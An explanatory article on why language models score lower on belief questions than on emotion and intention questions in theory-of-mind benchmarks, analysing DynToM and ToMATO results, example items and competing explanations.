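# Why language models do worse on beliefs than on emotions and intentions in theory-of-mind tests

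## Belief, emotion and intention questions in tests of language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and to use those states in reasoning. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue and respond to text. Researchers test its theory of mind by giving it a short story or conversation and asking what a character believes, feels or intends. In some of these tests, including the 2025 benchmark DynToM (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers), models identify characters' feelings more reliably than their beliefs. One suggested reason is that writers tend to show feelings openly and leave readers to infer beliefs.

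### The kinds of mental state

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have one. Child psychologists adopted the term and developed their own tests. In *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020) found 220 such tests in 830 studies of children under six. They sorted the tests into seven categories and called the scheme Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS.

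| Category | Something a child has to understand | Studies with such a test |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A person who missed a change still thinks things are as they were | 627 |
| Emotions | A person may feel one thing and show another | 198 |
| Desires | Two people may want different things | 178 |
| Knowledge | A person who has not looked in a box may not know what is in it | 163 |
| Percepts | A person on the other side of the table has a different view | 97 |
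| Intentions | The same act may be deliberate or an accident | 36 |
| Non-literal communication | A sarcastic speaker does not mean the words literally | 30 |

Many studies used tests from more than one category. A belief here is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. Knowledge tests mostly concern who saw or heard something, or was otherwise in a position to learn it. A desire is something a person wants, and an intention is something the person means to do. Benchmark builders sometimes merge the two, as in *Jev-ToM* (2026), which puts goals, desires and intentions in one group.

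Three quarters of the child studies tested beliefs, and fewer than one in twenty tested intentions. This imbalance carried over to tests of language models. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the ATOMS categories to survey the newer benchmarks. They found that beliefs were again the most studied mental state and that most of the benchmarks derive from classic psychological tests.

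The categories also overlap. In one test that Beaudoin and colleagues classified under beliefs, a character is happy to see a can of her favourite drink because she does not know that someone has replaced the contents. The question is about her emotion, but a child has to work out her belief to answer it correctly.

### One story, three questions

Nobody can see, hear or feel another person's mental state, which Leslie (2000) called the fundamental problem of theory of mind. In life, then, people have to infer all of them. On paper it is different, because a writer can simply put a mental state into words. Take this story:

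> Nadia reads on the departures board that the Leeds train leaves from platform 2. She tells her brother Karim that she is *going to surprise their mother at dinner*, puts on her headphones and goes into the station bookshop. A loudspeaker announces that the Leeds train will now leave from platform 9. Karim, waiting outside, hears it. Nadia comes out of the shop *beaming*, with a present under her arm.

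The first phrase in italics answers the question "What does Nadia intend to do this evening?" almost word for word. Answering "How does she feel as she leaves the shop?" takes only a very short inference, because "beaming" is a conventional sign of happiness, though it does not name a feeling.

Which platform does Nadia think her train leaves from? No words in the story give the answer, and the reader has to supply it:

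1. What happened: the train moved from platform 2 to platform 9.
2. Who learned of it: Karim heard the announcement. Nadia was in the shop with her headphones on, and nobody told her afterwards.
3. What Nadia therefore believes: platform 2, the last thing she read.

The reader also has to assume that the headphones blocked out the loudspeaker and that she did not glance at the board on her way out. Platform 9 is a tempting wrong answer because it is the true platform and the one mentioned later in the text.

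Whether a reader has to infer a belief or an emotion depends on how the story is written, not on the nature of beliefs and emotions. Suppose Nadia says as she leaves the shop, "Platform 2, I'm sure of it." She is no longer beaming, and the bookseller has just sold the last copy of the book her mother wanted to someone else. Her words state her belief, but the reader has to infer her disappointment from what she wanted and what happened. Comparing belief questions with emotion questions is therefore partly a comparison between stories that leave a mental state to be inferred and stories that state it.

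The emotion question may also measure something other than theory of mind. In the psychological model that Beaudoin and colleagues used to decide what counts as theory of mind, a separate and simpler system reads feelings from a face or tone of voice. Another separate system links situations with feelings, as when people in black at a cemetery suggest sadness. By that standard, "beaming" hardly tests theory of mind. However, this distinction is hard to maintain. Even in Beaudoin and colleagues' own inventory, 19 of the 37 emotion tests concern the feelings that a situation typically produces.

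### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known belief test is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, but most three-year-olds choose the box. Experimenters add control questions, such as where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child followed the story.

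The test gives Sally a false belief so that a child cannot predict where she will search just by knowing where the marble is. If the marble had stayed in the basket, the child could predict her search correctly without thinking about her mind. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces this reasoning to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper.

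The task, along with an earlier version about a boy named Maxi and his chocolate, became the standard test because it showed a striking change with age. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that preschool children went from below chance to above it across countries and versions of the task. The younger children scored below chance because they consistently gave the real location rather than guessing. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of the mind changes at this age. A small child can think of a desire as a pull towards something in the world, but to understand a belief, the child needs the idea of a representation, a picture of the world that may be wrong. If that is correct, beliefs could be harder to understand than desires or feelings, even when a story states them plainly.

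Bloom and German doubted that the false-belief task isolates a concept of belief. To pass, a child must also follow two characters, notice that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version in which an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows, although nobody in that task has a false belief. A child can thus fail a belief question because of memory, attention or a tendency to answer with the known facts, so failure alone does not show that a child or a language model lacks a concept of belief.

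A model's success on these tests is also open to question. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computations. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, and the robot would pass without showing that it recognises itself.

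Questions about Sally's belief are first-order, meaning they concern what A believes, feels or intends. A second-order question concerns what B thinks A believes, feels or intends. In the classic example, by Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer, John and Mary are in a park with an ice-cream van. After Mary goes home, the ice-cream man tells John that he is moving his van to the church. On the way there, he meets Mary and tells her too. The second-order question is where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John does not know that she has heard about the move. Mary's belief about the van is true, but John is wrong about what she believes. Second-order questions can also be about emotions, as in "How does Karim think Nadia feels?"

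### From stories to multiple-choice items

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) turned such stories into a test that a program can generate in bulk from a small grammar of people, objects, places and actions. Each story is a few sentences long. In each, Anne moves the milk from the fridge to the pantry. If Sally stays and watches, she will look in the pantry, and Anne expects her to. If Sally leaves before the move, she will look in the fridge, and Anne expects that. In the last version, Sally leaves before the move and returns after Anne has gone. Under the dataset's rules, anyone who enters a room sees where everything is, so Sally will look in the pantry while Anne still thinks she will look in the fridge. Each story type also comes with memory and reality questions. A program that always named the first location, or always the last,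 would answer some of the questions correctly but never the whole set.

Later benchmark developers moved away from fixed grammars. Chen and colleagues describe some benchmarks in which a language model fills in story templates, some that consist of conversations, and some that people wrote from scratch so that the items could not already be in any model's training data.

Many benchmarks use multiple choice, which lets a program score the answers. The tester gives the model the text, then the question and a set of options, as *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) describes for its dialogues. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. With four options, random guessing gives an accuracy of 25% on average.

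Much of a question's difficulty comes from its wrong options, or distractors. On the question about Nadia's platform, a reader who reports the facts instead of her belief will choose "platform 9", but hardly anyone will choose "platform 5". DynToM's stories run over several scenes. For a question about a character's belief in the first scene, *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025), which introduced DynToM, takes some distractors from the character's emotion, intention and action in that scene and others from the character's beliefs in later scenes. A model can therefore go wrong by choosing something other than a belief or by choosing a belief from the wrong scene.

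Distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, complicate any comparison between kinds of question. "Delighted" is easy to tell from "furious" but much harder to tell from "relieved" or "proud". If the distractors in a benchmark's belief questions are more similar to the right answer than those in its emotion questions, belief scores will be lower even if the inferences are equally hard. Chen and colleagues point out another limit of multiple choice, which is that the scorer sees only the final option and cannot tell whether the model understood the question.

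In the simplest set-up, the model answers immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester asks it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Reasoning models do this without being asked, because their developers have trained them to work through a long chain of reasoning first. Either way, the model can write down an intermediate result, such as that Nadia missed the announcement, and use it in the next step. If belief questions are hard because they take several steps, writing out the steps should help more with them than with questions about feelings that are obvious from the text.

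### Three meanings of "implicit"

Researchers who call a belief implicit can mean that the story doesn't state it, that a reader needs several steps to infer it, or that it contradicts the facts of the story. All three are true in the original story about Nadia and in the Sally-Anne task, but small changes to a story can make some of them true without the others.

| Version of the story | Is the belief in the text? | Steps to infer it | Is the belief false? |
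|---|---|---|---|
| The platform changes, and the narrator adds that Nadia still thinks it is platform 2 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Nadia reads "platform 2" on the board, and nothing changes | No | One | No |
| Nadia misses the announcement, but Karim slips a note with the new platform into her bag, and she reads it at the till | No | Several | No |
| The original story | No | Several | Yes |

A low score on the original version does not show which property caused the difficulty. Finding out requires changing one property while keeping the others the same. Some experiments on language models state the character's thought, some add steps between the evidence and the belief, and some change only whether the character learns of an event. The explanation that beliefs must be inferred in several steps from indirect evidence concerns whether the thought is stated and how many steps the inference takes.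 It does not cover whether the belief is false, so a difficulty specific to false beliefs would need a different explanation.

Researchers use "implicit" and "explicit" in different ways. Psychologists who work with infants call a task implicit when they watch where the child looks instead of asking a question. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) classes DynToM's questions about a character's current belief as "explicit" because they are directly about the belief, even when the story doesn't state it and the reader has to infer it, for example from who was in the room. It contrasts these with "applied" questions, which in DynToM are about how a state changes between scenes. *Jev-ToM* similarly distinguishes attributing a belief to someone from applying it, for example to predict what the person will do.

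## DynToM: a 13-point gap and the explanation offered for it

DynToM tests whether language models can follow mental states as they change. Yang Xiao, Jiashuo Wang and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University built it because the questions in earlier benchmarks were mostly about a single moment. In each DynToM story, two characters meet five times, and the main character's beliefs, feelings and plans shift from one meeting to the next. Only one paragraph of *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* discusses the difference between belief and emotion scores, which the project did not set out to compare.

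### How the researchers built the test

The answers came first and the stories second. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They drew a location and two characters at random from lists of places, names, jobs, levels of education and personality types. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, made up a relationship between the two.
2. GPT-4-Turbo wrote down what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each of five scenes, with a reason for every change. The prompt specified that beliefs influence emotions, that beliefs and emotions influence intentions, and that all three influence actions.
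3. GPT-4-Turbo turned the states for each scene into some background text and a short dialogue.
4. The researchers filled in question templates and took both the right and the wrong options from the states written in step 2.

Four annotators checked the results along the way and threw out 8% of the characters and relationships, about 15% of the sequences of mental states, and about 11% of the scenes.

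One published example is about John, who teaches people to operate machinery at a community centre, and his colleague Beverly, who has a doctorate. In the first scene, John believes that Beverly might think less of him because he has less formal education. He feels insecure and anxious, intends to prove his competence, and shows off his skill with the machines. Beverly praises him, and in the second scene he believes that she respects his skills, feels relieved and proud, and suggests a joint project. John's first belief is false, since Beverly tells him she has always admired his work. He misjudged her opinion of him, whereas Sally's false belief came from not seeing Anne move the marble.

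The finished benchmark has 1,100 of these contexts, 5,500 scenes and 78,100 questions, or 71 questions per context. Twenty of the 71 are each about one of the four states in one of the five scenes, and they all follow the same pattern, as in "What is the belief of Angela Hwang in scenario 1?" Most of the other 51 are change questions, about whether, why or how a state changed between scenes, and some are about how one state influenced another.

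### The averages and the hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or slightly earlier. The models averaged 54.7% on the single-scene questions about emotions, 51.3% on actions, 45.0% on intentions and 41.7% on beliefs, which is 13 percentage points below emotions.

The researchers attributed the difference to "the inherently implicit nature of beliefs". They wrote that emotions and intentions tend to show in what characters do or openly say, while readers often need "multi-step inference from indirect evidence" to work out a belief, for example from the course of the conversation or from what a character does. They called this a hypothesis and did not test it. They did not compare scenes that state a belief with scenes where the reader must infer it, or count the steps each inference takes.

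The hypothesis is that stories show emotions and intentions more openly than beliefs, and that this openness makes the questions easier for models. If both claims are true, models should do clearly better on intentions than on beliefs, as they do on emotions. On average, though, they score only 3.3 points higher on intentions than on beliefs, and almost 10 points lower on intentions than on emotions.

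### Model by model

The models' results differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives accuracy on single-scene questions in per cent, and its last two columns give the gaps in percentage points.

| | Belief | Intention | Emotion | Action | Emotion minus belief | Intention minus belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 72.0 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
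| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8 | 82.8 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 28.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.5 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 80.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 | 22.4 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 8.4 | −9.2 |
| GLM-4 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 43.9 | 40.4 | 14.4 | −1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23.3 | 32.9 | 46.2 | 40.3 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.2 | 25.1 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.3 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.6 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 | −1.7 | −2.8 |
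| Average of the ten models | 41.7 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Ten graduate students | 83.8 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 5.7 | −4.8 |

The four strongest models all fit the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Compared with their scores on beliefs, they average 15.9 points higher on emotions and 9.7 points higher on intentions. Without Llama-3.1-70B, these gaps shrink to 11.8 and 7.3 points. Llama scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on emotions but 15 points lower on beliefs, so a model can be excellent at one kind of question and mediocre at the other.

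Four of the six weaker models do better on beliefs than on intentions. The six average 22.4% on beliefs and 21.5% on intentions, which is why the average gap for all ten models is only 3.3 points. The advantage for emotions is more consistent, appearing in every model except DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite's scores probably have little to do with theory of mind. A single-scene question has up to eight options, so random guessing in the right format would score about 12.5%, but this model scored between 2.8% and 6.5%. The model had to give its answers to a batch of questions in JSON, a machine-readable format, and only an exact match with the answer key counted as correct. The format given in the prompt also listed only the letters a to d. Malformed replies are a likely cause, although the researchers do not report how many there were.

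Very low scores do not create the gap between beliefs and emotions, however. Leaving out DeepSeek-V2-Lite widens it from 13.0 to 14.7 points.

### How people did

Ten graduate students answered the questions for 330 of the contexts. They also did better on emotions than on beliefs, but only by 5.7 points, about a third of the gap for the four strongest models. The belief questions therefore seem to be harder in themselves, but part of the difficulty seems particular to the models.

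Belief is also the only state on which no model reached the students' average. GPT-4o beat the students by 2.2 points on emotions, 8.5 on intentions and 18.4 on actions, but trailed them by 2.9 on beliefs. A general weakness in reading the stories would not produce this pattern.

The students' scores for intentions are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If the stories show intentions more openly than beliefs, people should find intentions easier too, but the students scored 4.8 points lower on intentions than on beliefs. This difference could be chance, because there were only ten students and their scores varied widely. The standard deviation was 16.4 points for beliefs and 21.4 for intentions, so each average is uncertain by roughly five to seven points.

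The students scored lowest on actions, at 76.7%. It is strange that they found it harder to say what a character did than what the character believed. They may have mixed up the categories, for example by choosing an intention when the question was about an action. They may also have been tired, since the sample contained 23,430 questions, or more than 2,300 per student if they shared the work equally. Whatever the reason, human scores on DynToM reflect more than how well people understand the characters.

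### Change questions

The gap between beliefs and emotions disappears on the change questions. The ten models averaged 25.8% on both, with 24.0% on intentions and 23.0% on actions. The exact tie is partly a coincidence, because the four strongest models did slightly better on emotions (40.0%) than on beliefs (38.6%), while the weaker models did slightly worse on emotions. But even for the strongest models, the gap shrank from 15.9 points to about 1.5.

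This is a problem for the hypothesis. A model needs to know what John believed in both scenes to say whether his belief changed between them. If beliefs are hard to infer from a single scene, the model should face that difficulty twice.

Other difficulties may have hidden it, such as the length of the story. Xiao and colleagues extended some stories to seven scenes and found that GPT-4o's accuracy on change questions fell from 56% for the change between the first two scenes to 26% for the change between the third and fourth. When they deleted everything after the fourth scene, accuracy on that later change rose to 47%. The model had more trouble with a change in the middle of a long text than with the same change near the end of a shorter one, and that would affect all mental states alike.

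The answer options are another difficulty. In one story, a student called Melissa is anxious in the first scene and more hopeful in the second, after a talk with her classmate Jerry. The question is why her emotion changed, and it has sixteen options. The right answer is "Positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions." A wrong one is "Jerry's conversation influences her belief." In the story, though, the conversation leads Melissa to believe that some people care about her, and this makes her feel optimistic. The second option is therefore true of how the change began, and is wrong only because it names a belief when the question is about an emotion. A reader who understands Melissa perfectly well could still choose it.

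The researchers also looked at how GPT-4o's mistakes on these questions depend on its mistakes about single scenes. They grouped each change question with the questions that a model has to answer first. For a question about whether a belief changed, these include what the character believed in each of the two scenes. They then sorted the groups by outcome:

| Answers to the earlier questions | Answer to the change question | The researchers' term | Share of groups, depending on the state |
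|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | Fully correct | 13–17% |
| All right | Wrong | Local error | 13–18% |
| At least one wrong | Right | Restoration error | 8–16% |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Full error | 50–58% |

Beliefs had the highest share of full errors, at 58%. This fits with beliefs being the weakest point, but it is not independent evidence. A single mistake on an earlier question is enough to move a group out of the first two rows, and GPT-4o makes more mistakes about beliefs than about the other states, so we would expect a higher share of full errors from its single-scene scores. The analysis also doesn't show whether GPT-4o failed to infer a belief or picked one from the wrong scene.

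### Writing out the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting did not raise the average score on beliefs, although it ought to help most with questions that take several steps. With it, the ten models averaged 41.4% on beliefs, 45.3% on intentions and 53.2% on emotions. The gap between emotions and beliefs narrowed from 13.0 to 11.8 points only because the emotion scores fell.

The gap grew slightly for the four strongest models, from 15.9 to 16.3 points. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.2 points on beliefs, and the other three each lost slightly less than 2 points.

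This counts against the idea that the number of steps is the problem, but it was not a strong test. The prompt asked the models to think step by step about a whole batch of questions and then give all the answers together, so a model could answer without working through a given belief. None of the ten was a reasoning model, either. Xiao and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning and concluded that it tended to treat each scene separately without comparing them. That could explain the poor results on change questions, but a question about one scene doesn't require that comparison.

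### Do the stories really hide beliefs?

The hypothesis assumes that DynToM's stories show beliefs less openly than emotions and intentions, but there are reasons to doubt this. The prompt for writing the dialogues, reproduced in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, required each conversation to "clearly show the mental states of the characters" and made no exception for beliefs. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4o did better than people on many single-scene questions because these depend on "semantic matching of explicitly stated mental states". That explanation is compatible with the hypothesis only if the stories state beliefs much less often than other mental states.

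In John's story they are stated somewhat less often:

| Scene | John's belief in the answer key | What the background text contains | John's emotion in the answer key | What the background text contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beverly might think less of him | Only that he is insecure about his education compared with hers | Insecure, anxious | He "feels insecure" |
| 2 | Beverly respects his skills | She has praised his expertise | Relieved, proud | He "feels more confident" |
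| 3 | Beverly might now expect more from him | He worries that she might have higher expectations | Pressured, overwhelmed | It makes him "feel pressured" |
| 4 | Beverly appreciates his honesty | He "believes that Beverly values his honesty" | Content, valued | His "sense of worth" has grown |
| 5 | They can reach a larger audience | He proposes a community-wide event | Ambitious, excited | He "feels ambitious" |

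The text names the emotion in three scenes and nearly does in the other two. It states the belief in the third and fourth scenes, but the reader has to infer it in the other three. This fits the hypothesis so far, except that the inferences are short. Going from "she praised him" to "he thinks she respects his skills" takes one step.

John's intentions do not fit this explanation. He intends first to prove his competence, then to engage more openly with Beverly, manage her expectations, go on being honest, and finally propose a community-wide event. The background text states only the last of these. In this story, intentions are harder to find in the text than beliefs, yet the four strongest models all did better on intentions than on beliefs across the whole benchmark.

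The first scene of Melissa's story opens by stating that she "believes that no one sees her as someone who will succeed", and that this belief makes her anxious and insecure. The next two scenes also state what she has come to believe. So if a model gets questions about her beliefs wrong, it can't be because it had to infer those beliefs from indirect evidence.

Two stories out of 1,100 are too few to judge the benchmark by, but the hypothesis could be checked with the existing stories. Someone could mark which scenes state the belief outright and compare the models' accuracy on those scenes with their accuracy on the others. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between emotions and beliefs should be much smaller in the scenes that state the belief.

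### Other explanations for the gap

Distractors from other scenes may cause more errors on belief questions than on emotion questions. One wrong option for John's belief in the fourth scene is that Beverly respects his skills, which he came to believe in the second scene. Nothing has happened since then to change his mind, so he presumably still believes it. The option is wrong in the answer key because the fourth scene is about his honesty.

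Emotions are less of a problem, because they tend to pass. John feels relief and pride in the second scene but pressure by the third. When a question asks for a character's "belief" without saying what the belief is about, several options may be true, and the test-taker has to guess which one the scene was meant to illustrate. This ambiguity has nothing to do with inference in several steps, and it would lower people's scores as well as models', as the students' smaller gap suggests.

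The emotion, intention and action used as the other distractors are easy to rule out when they look different from the right answer. It is easy, for example, to tell that "Insecure, anxious" describes a feeling and "Demonstrates expertise" doesn't. Beliefs are sometimes harder to distinguish from feelings. A sample question in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* asks why John's *belief* changed from "feeling inferior" to "feeling respected", and the answer key lists "valued" among his *emotions*, although feeling valued is largely a matter of believing that someone values you. A model that confuses the categories would lose points even if it understood the character.

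Each of these explanations implies different errors. If models mostly choose beliefs from other scenes, the likely cause is that beliefs persist or that the models lose track of which scene is which. If they mostly choose an emotion or intention from the right scene, the likely cause is the blurred categories. DynToM reports the models' accuracy but not which wrong options they chose. Comparing DynToM with a benchmark whose distractors are selected differently, such as ToMATO, would be another way to test the explanations.

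GPT-4-Turbo wrote both the lists of mental states and the scenes meant to express them. The answer key is based on what each scene was supposed to express, even if the scene failed to express it. An emotion takes one word to express and a belief usually takes a clause, so a belief may be more likely to go unexpressed in the dialogue. In that case no reader could find the right answer in the text. The annotators rated how well each scene matched its list, which should have removed the worst cases, and the students' 83.8% on beliefs suggests that most of the questions can be answered. GPT-4-Turbo also shows no sign of having benefited from writing the material, since it had the lowest belief score of the four strong models.

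### Scores since 2024

Newer small models still score low on DynToM. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 3,000 of the questions. They scored from 13.0% to 35.7%, and the best of them reached only 42.2% when the prompt included a table of the correct mental states for every scene.

Larger and more recent systems do far better. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) tested systems on 1,420 questions from 20 of the contexts. The paper's own system scored 96.48%. It uses a language model to generate up to three ways a character might interpret an event, rates 40 aspects of the character's state of mind under each interpretation, and carries traces of earlier events forward to later ones. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 84.35%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4o on the full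 benchmark two years earlier. The best existing method designed for theory of mind, *PICTURE* (2026), scored 80.85%. It states explicitly that a character doesn't know something, instead of hiding that information.

Most of Gemini-3.8-Flash's errors were on questions about why a state changed. It scored only 43.75% on these, while Wang and Tong's system scored 97.50%. Each context has 16 such questions, one for each state at each of the four transitions, which makes 320 in the sample. Gemini-3.8-Flash therefore answered about 96% of the other questions correctly. A model that can nearly always identify what a character believes or feels, and whether that has changed, probably has some idea why it changed. Judging by Melissa's question, some of the errors may come from answer options that are true but belong to the wrong category.

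Wang and Tong do not break their results down by mental state, so it is unclear whether Gemini-3.8-Flash is still worse at beliefs than at emotions. Their sample contains 100 single-scene questions about beliefs and 100 about emotions, so 13 more mistakes on beliefs than on emotions would match the 13-point gap of 2024. The model made roughly 42 mistakes outside the "why" questions, enough for a difference of that size to be possible.

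## ToMATO: every mental state as an unspoken thought

DynToM's stories show some mental states more openly than others, so its scores cannot separate the effect of the kind of state from that of how openly the text shows it. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT came closer to separating the two in *ToMATO* (2025). Their benchmark consists of conversations between two language models that play human characters. Before each line of dialogue, the speaking model writes a private thought, which the test-taker never sees. That thought is the right answer to a question about what the speaker believes, feels, intends, wants or knows at that moment. When asked about the speaker's own state, the tested models do about as well on beliefs as on emotions.

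### How private thoughts become answers

The researchers call their method inner-speech prompting, and *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* later borrowed it for its own dialogues. It works like this:

1. The researchers took 160 scenarios, including persuasion and bargaining, from an earlier collection called SOTOPIA. They cast five pairs of characters in each, which made 800 conversations.
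2. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, played both characters. Each character had a goal and a personality that the other could not see.
3. The researchers supplied the first words of each thought and the model completed it. The first speaker's thoughts open with "I think", "I feel", "I will", "I want" or "I know". The second speaker's thoughts are about the first speaker, as in "I think that she feels". All the thoughts in a conversation concern the same kind of state.
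4. After each thought, the model spoke a sentence or two "based on your thought", as its instructions put it.
5. A program deleted the thoughts. The first speaker's thoughts became the answers to first-order questions, and the second speaker's became the answers to second-order questions.
6. For the wrong options, the program picked three thoughts that the same speaker had at other points in the conversation.

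Human reviewers judged that 92% of the original 11,200 questions had exactly one right answer. The researchers kept only those that also passed a check by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and removed 47 unsuitable conversations, which left 5,401 questions.

In one conversation, Liam asks his friend Ethan why he has been distant. Ethan admits that his restaurant is doing badly and that he is behind on his bills. Liam tells him he won't sort it out alone and offers to look at his finances. Ethan replies that he doesn't want to be a burden, but then accepts. How does Ethan think Liam feels at this point? The options, in shortened form, are:

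- A: concerned and keen to help, but a little worried about getting involved
- B: determined and serious, taking charge of the situation
- C: concerned and annoyed, because he saw this coming and Ethan didn't come to him sooner
- D: warm and happy to be able to help

The answer is C. All four options describe feelings, so a test-taker cannot rule any out as the wrong kind of mental state, as they can with some of DynToM's distractors. Option B also fits Liam's offer quite well. The best clue to C is Liam's next line, where he tells Ethan not to be so stubborn next time and to come to him sooner. The model playing Ethan had not seen that line when it wrote the thought, but the test-taker reads the whole conversation.

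### First-order questions

The table gives accuracy on first-order questions in per cent, and its last two columns give the gaps in percentage points. The word-matching rule is a program that picks the option sharing the most words with the question. Random guessing would score 25%.

| | Belief | Emotion | Intention | Desire | Knowledge | Emotion minus belief | Intention minus belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
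| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 74.8 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.5 | 80.4 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 73.5 | −1.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.2 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 74.7 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 81.9 | 73.3 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.0 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 63.5 | −3.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 74.7 | 62.5 | −1.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 64.1 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 53.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
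| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.7 | 61.3 | 56.6 | 69.8 | 56.1 | 2.6 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 60.1 | 47.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Average of the nine models | 68.8 | 69.1 | 71.6 | 77.3 | 64.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Word-matching rule | 40.8 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 32.0 | 42.3 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
| People | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 6.3 | 9.4 |

The average gap between emotions and beliefs is 0.4 points on ToMATO, compared with 13.0 on DynToM. Five models do slightly better on emotions and four slightly worse. With about 500 questions of each kind, chance could easily produce a difference of up to five points for a single model, but it would be very unlikely to hide a 13-point gap.

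The choice of models doesn't explain the change. In DynToM, Llama-3.1-70B did 28 points better on emotions than on beliefs, and Mixtral-8x7B did 23 points better. On ToMATO, Llama has almost no gap and Mixtral does slightly better on beliefs. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested GPT-4o on ToMATO and found that it scored 84.4% on first-order beliefs and 84.8% on emotions, compared with a gap of almost 11 points in DynToM. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 86.6% on beliefs and 86.7% on emotions.

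More recently, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 80.3% on beliefs and 79.7% on emotions in *Jev-ToM*, which used 1,396 of the questions and did not report first- and second-order questions separately. But overall scores are hard to compare between papers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, scored 81.6% in *Jev-ToM* and 55.8% in the original experiment.

Shinoda and colleagues warn that Llama models have an unfair advantage because Llama-3-70B wrote the thoughts. They also show that familiarity with the material can greatly improve a model's score. After they trained Llama-3-8B on 7,000 extra questions made in the same way, its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 74.6% on the types of scenario it had trained on and from 44.8% to 67.9% on new types, but fell from 63.9% to 46.7% on SocialIQa, a different test of social reasoning. The model had apparently learned what ToMATO's answers look like without getting better at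 understanding people. However, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini also score nearly the same on beliefs and emotions, so that near-tie does not depend on the Llama models' advantage.

Models score 2.8 points higher on intentions than on beliefs on average, close to the 3.3-point gap on DynToM. Compared with beliefs, they score 8.5 points higher on desires and 4.4 points lower on knowledge. So some states are easier than others even when all the characters' thoughts are deleted. Shinoda and colleagues point out that children also understand desires before beliefs. A simpler possible explanation for the higher scores on desires is that people who are bargaining or persuading tend to make clear what they want.

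The human scores are too uncertain to show whether beliefs are harder for people. Crowdworkers answered 480 questions, 32 in each of fifteen groups. Out of 32, they got 28 right on first-order beliefs, 30 on emotions and 31 on intentions, so the belief score was lower by only two or three questions.

### Second-order questions and false beliefs

A false belief in ToMATO is a mistake about another person's mind, such as thinking that someone is relieved when she is frustrated, rather than about where an object is, like Sally's belief about her marble. Human annotators and GPT-4o mini compared what the first speaker thought with what the second speaker took that thought to be. The researchers classed a belief as false if most of the annotators and GPT-4o mini agreed that the second speaker had at least partly misunderstood. The right answer to the question is the second speaker's mistaken view.

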